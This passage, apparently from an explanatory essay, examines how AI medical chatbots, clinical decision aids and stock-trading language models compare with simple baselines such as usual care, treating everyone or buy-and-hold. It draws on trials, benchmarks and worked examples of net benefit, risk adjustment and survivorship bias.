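| People using their usual sources | about 47% | about 43% |

(The last row is an estimate from the published comparisons. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.)

A developer could truthfully advertise the 94.9%, but chatbot users did no better than people who did what they would have done anyway. They were worse at naming conditions, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (1.45 to 2.13) makes chance an unlikely explanation. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing the level of care, which matters more to a sick person. With 600 answers in each group, the margin of error for each difference is about 6 percentage points, so a chatbot could still have helped or harmed these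 decisions a little.

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the person's first message left out important details. GPT-4o also gave conflicting advice to two people who described nearly the same symptoms of a brain hemorrhage. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

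People then did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both much more often than the real participants did. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would have expected a benefit that real users didn't get.

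The experiment is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened and its scenarios covered common conditions that are easy to look up. The models also date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. But the chatbots could already give the right answer in most cases, so better medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem. A newer model would have to ask better questions and give clearer answers.

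### Newer trials and their control groups

Asking better questions seems to help AI agents make more accurate diagnoses. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to talk to one of five AI agents. Agents that conducted a full interview before suggesting a diagnosis were much more accurate than those that let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The odds of a correct diagnosis were also 2.56 times as high for the AI as for independent clinicians.

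However, the clinicians worked from the AI's conversation and could not ask their own questions, so they were a weaker baseline than a doctor seeing a patient in person. The accuracy figures are also based on a few hundred people who reported a diagnosis from their own clinician. Every participant used an AI agent, so the study can't show whether anyone made better decisions than they would have without one.

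Many other trials also lack a control group without AI. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which recruited through the Google Health app, compared two versions of a specialized agent with a plain chatbot. Agent users were more likely to feel prepared for their appointment, but the control group also used AI, and feeling prepared does not show that their care improved. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave a chatbot to both groups in a trial of 2,113 people in China. Only one group also got short training videos, so the trial measured the value of the videos. They ruled out an ordinary-care group because doctors were so scarce and those available were reluctant to have their routine work recorded.

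A control group without AI can still be a poor baseline. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a plan for a review of such trials, warns that researchers often compare an engaging chatbot with very basic educational material. If the chatbot users then report feeling better, the reason may be the attention they got rather than the advice.

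*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared using a chatbot with not using one, among 2,069 patients in China who were about to see a specialist. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had talked to the chatbot first, and communication was easier. The chatbot therefore improved on ordinary practice in time and convenience, but these measures don't show whether the patients' health improved. These patients had also already decided to see a doctor, whereas Bean's participants had to decide whether they needed one.

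Most of the debate about how well chatbots judge urgency concerns chatbots tested alone. *CARE-Bench* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the study forced the chatbot to choose from four lettered answers and did not let it ask questions. They tested five general-purpose models with messages written the way patients write, and blame the exam format for the failures. Their objection is fair, but they did not test ChatGPT Health. Neither test shows whether people would have judged the emergencies better on their own.

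### AI help for clinicians in Kenya

The best evidence on patients' health comes from a trial in which the AI advised clinicians. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to use their clinics' record system with or without a language model that checked their work. The main outcome was whether treatment had failed within 14 days, as judged by experts.

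Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. But the groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% range 45% lower to 8% higher). In absolute terms, the range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible, and the model cost only 4 cents per patient.

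The AI improved the clinicians' notes. The odds that experts rated a diagnosis or treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI. If the trial had measured only the quality of notes, the AI would have looked like a clear success.

Clinicians often didn't follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% in part, and ignored the rest. The experts thought most of these decisions were unjustified.

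### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents debate a case, and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the project, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary and asks for further details or tests. Another language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full record and reveals a finding only when asked. Each exercise also adds up what the visits and tests would cost.

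MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. How large the gain is depends on which doctors one compares it with. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives these figures:

| | Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO's accuracy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references | 22% | 3.8 |
| Journal cases, doctors with textbooks and web searches | 36% | 2.3 |
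| Emergency department cases, doctors | 47% | 1.7 |

Microsoft's first announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), put MAI-DxO's accuracy at more than four times the doctors'. Letting the doctors look things up, as they do at work, removes much of that advantage. MAI-DxO got 80% of the emergency cases right, and these are more relevant to most patients because they come from ordinary hospital visits.

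These gaps are far too large to be luck, and they show that the system is better than general practitioners and general internists at solving written cases. But a generalist who saw one of the journal cases in practice would refer the patient to a specialist or a team, and the study didn't include specialists. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, much of the improvement came from the underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. A hospital deciding whether to buy MAI-DxO should therefore compare it with asking one of those models directly.

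EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study also doesn't show what happens to patients. A doctor would probably read the system's diagnosis and then decide. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both were worse than the model alone. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To measure the system's value, that study would need to compare patients whose doctors have the system with patients whose doctors don't.

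### Treating everyone and treating no one

A decision tool has two more free rivals, which are to treat everyone and to treat no one. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit in 2006 to compare a tool with both. It requires a threshold, the lowest risk of illness at which treatment is worthwhile. Someone who would treat at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts as one-ninth of the benefit of a necessary one. In general,

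net benefit = (ill people treated / all patients) − (healthy people treated / all patients) × p / (1 − p)

where p is the threshold. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and the threshold is 10%. Treating everyone reaches all 200, along with 800 healthy people:

0.200 − 0.800 × 1/9 = 0.111

An AI tool flags 150 of the ill and 400 of the healthy:

0.150 − 0.400 × 1/9 = 0.106

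The tool does worse than treating everyone. It spares 400 healthy people treatment, which is worth as much as treating 44 ill people, but it misses 50 who are ill. Percent correct gives the opposite ranking, since the tool is correct for 55% of patients and treating everyone is correct for only 20%. Treating no one would be correct for 80%, just as always forecasting "no tornado" was correct more often than Finley's forecasts were.

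The result depends on how harmful the treatment is:

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Use the tool | Treat no one | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0 | Treat everyone |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0 | Treat everyone |
| 15% | 0.059 | 0.079 | 0 | Use the tool |
| 20% | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | Use the tool |
| 30% | −0.143 | −0.021 | 0 | Treat no one |

The tool is the best of the three for thresholds between about 11% and 27%. For a cheap and harmless antibiotic, a doctor would do better to ignore the tool and treat every patient. For major surgery, a doctor with only this tool to go on would do better not to operate on anyone. The threshold is the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents, the same ratio that determined who could save money by following Finley's warnings.

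For a health chatbot, the "treat everyone" baseline is to tell every user to see a doctor. A chatbot is useful only if it does better than that fixed message, and testing this requires counting both the emergencies it misses and the needless visits it causes. Microsoft's 304 journal cases can't be used to count needless visits, because every patient in them had a disease that was hard to diagnose.

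### Buy-and-hold and index funds

For investors, the simplest default is to buy shares and keep them, known as buy-and-hold. An index fund does this for a whole market by holding every share in an index, usually in proportion to the companies' market value. Its fee is often below 0.1% a year.

The economist William Sharpe explained in 1991 why index funds are hard to beat. Suppose the market returns 8% in a year. Index funds earn 8% before fees. Investors who pick their own shares together hold the rest of the market in the same proportions, so they also average 8% before costs. If they pay 1% a year for research and trading while index funds charge 0.1%, they trail by an average of 0.9 percentage points. An AI system can still beat index funds, but only if other investors do worse.

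A fair comparison uses a default that matches the strategy. A program that trades only Tesla shares should have to beat holding Tesla shares. If a program keeps half its money in cash, the default should be half an index fund and half cash.

Risk needs the same treatment. Suppose that cash pays 4%, an index fund returns 10%, and an AI portfolio whose value swings one and a half times as much returns 14%. An investor could have had the same swings by borrowing 50 cents at 4% for every dollar of their own and putting it all in the index fund. That would have returned

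1.5 × 10% − 0.5 × 4% = 13%

So only one of the AI portfolio's four extra points could come from picking better shares. Trading costs could easily remove that point. A program that replaces its whole portfolio every week at a cost of 0.1% each time loses about 5% a year to trading costs.

### Language models that trade shares

Early papers on trading with language models reported large gains over buy-and-hold, but often for only a few well-known shares over less than a year. In 2025 Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues built FINSABER, a framework for testing such claims on more than 100 shares over two decades, and found that the advantages shrank sharply. The strategies took too little risk when the market rose, so they earned less than buy-and-hold, and too much when it fell, so they lost heavily.

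These were backtests, and the models' training data covered many of the years tested. A model that has memorized which shares went up should do better in a backtest than in real trading, which makes the poor results more convincing.

FINSABER also includes companies that later disappeared from the stock market. Leaving them out makes a strategy look better than it was. Suppose an investor puts equal amounts into 100 companies. Ten go bankrupt and the shares of the other 90 rise by 10%. The investor loses 1%, but a test of only the surviving companies shows a gain of 10%.

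Comparing the strategy with buy-and-hold on the same 90 shares removes only part of the survivorship bias. A program that buys more of a share whenever its price halves would look very good on these shares, because none of the 90 companies went bankrupt. If the test included all 100 companies, the program would also have put more money into the ten that went bankrupt.

The benchmark *StockBench*, also from 2025, avoids the memory problem by testing models on months after their training data ended. Language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, receive daily prices, company accounts and news, and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Most struggled to beat buy-and-hold, though several earned more or had smaller losses along the way. The test lasted only a few months and all the models traded the same shares, so it can expose careless trading, but the best results may have been luck.

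### FutureSearch's reported returns

Astral Codex Ten reported that a market-neutral portfolio, apparently FutureSearch's, beat the stock market by 25%. Such a portfolio combines shares with bets against other shares, so a rise or fall in the whole market has little effect on it.

The stock market is an odd baseline for a market-neutral portfolio, which is supposed to make money whatever the market does. Cash is a more natural one. Suppose that cash pays 4% and "beating the market by 25%" means 25 percentage points. The portfolio's margin over cash then depends on what the market did. If the market rose by 10%, the portfolio made 35%, which is 31 points more than cash. If the market fell by 10%, the portfolio made 15%, which is only 11 points more than cash.

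Whether such a result could be luck depends on how much the portfolio's returns vary and how long the record is. If its lead over the baseline averages 25 points a year and typically varies by 20 points from year to year, the usual test would take about five years of returns to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. If the lead varies by only 10 points, 15 months would be enough. Smaller leads take far longer to detect, about 196 years for a fund that beats its index by 2 points a year with yearly variation of 10 points.

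The claim is even harder to judge because companies don't publicize the AI funds that lost money. This makes AI funds look more profitable than they are, just as leaving bankrupt companies out of a backtest inflates its returns.

A 25% gain, even if real, would be the return on a company's own portfolio, which a program can run exactly as intended. People who ask a chatbot which shares to buy may act too late, sell in a panic or follow only half the advice, much as the patients and clinicians did. Testing whether the advice helps them would require a trial in which some investors get the chatbot and others buy an index fund.
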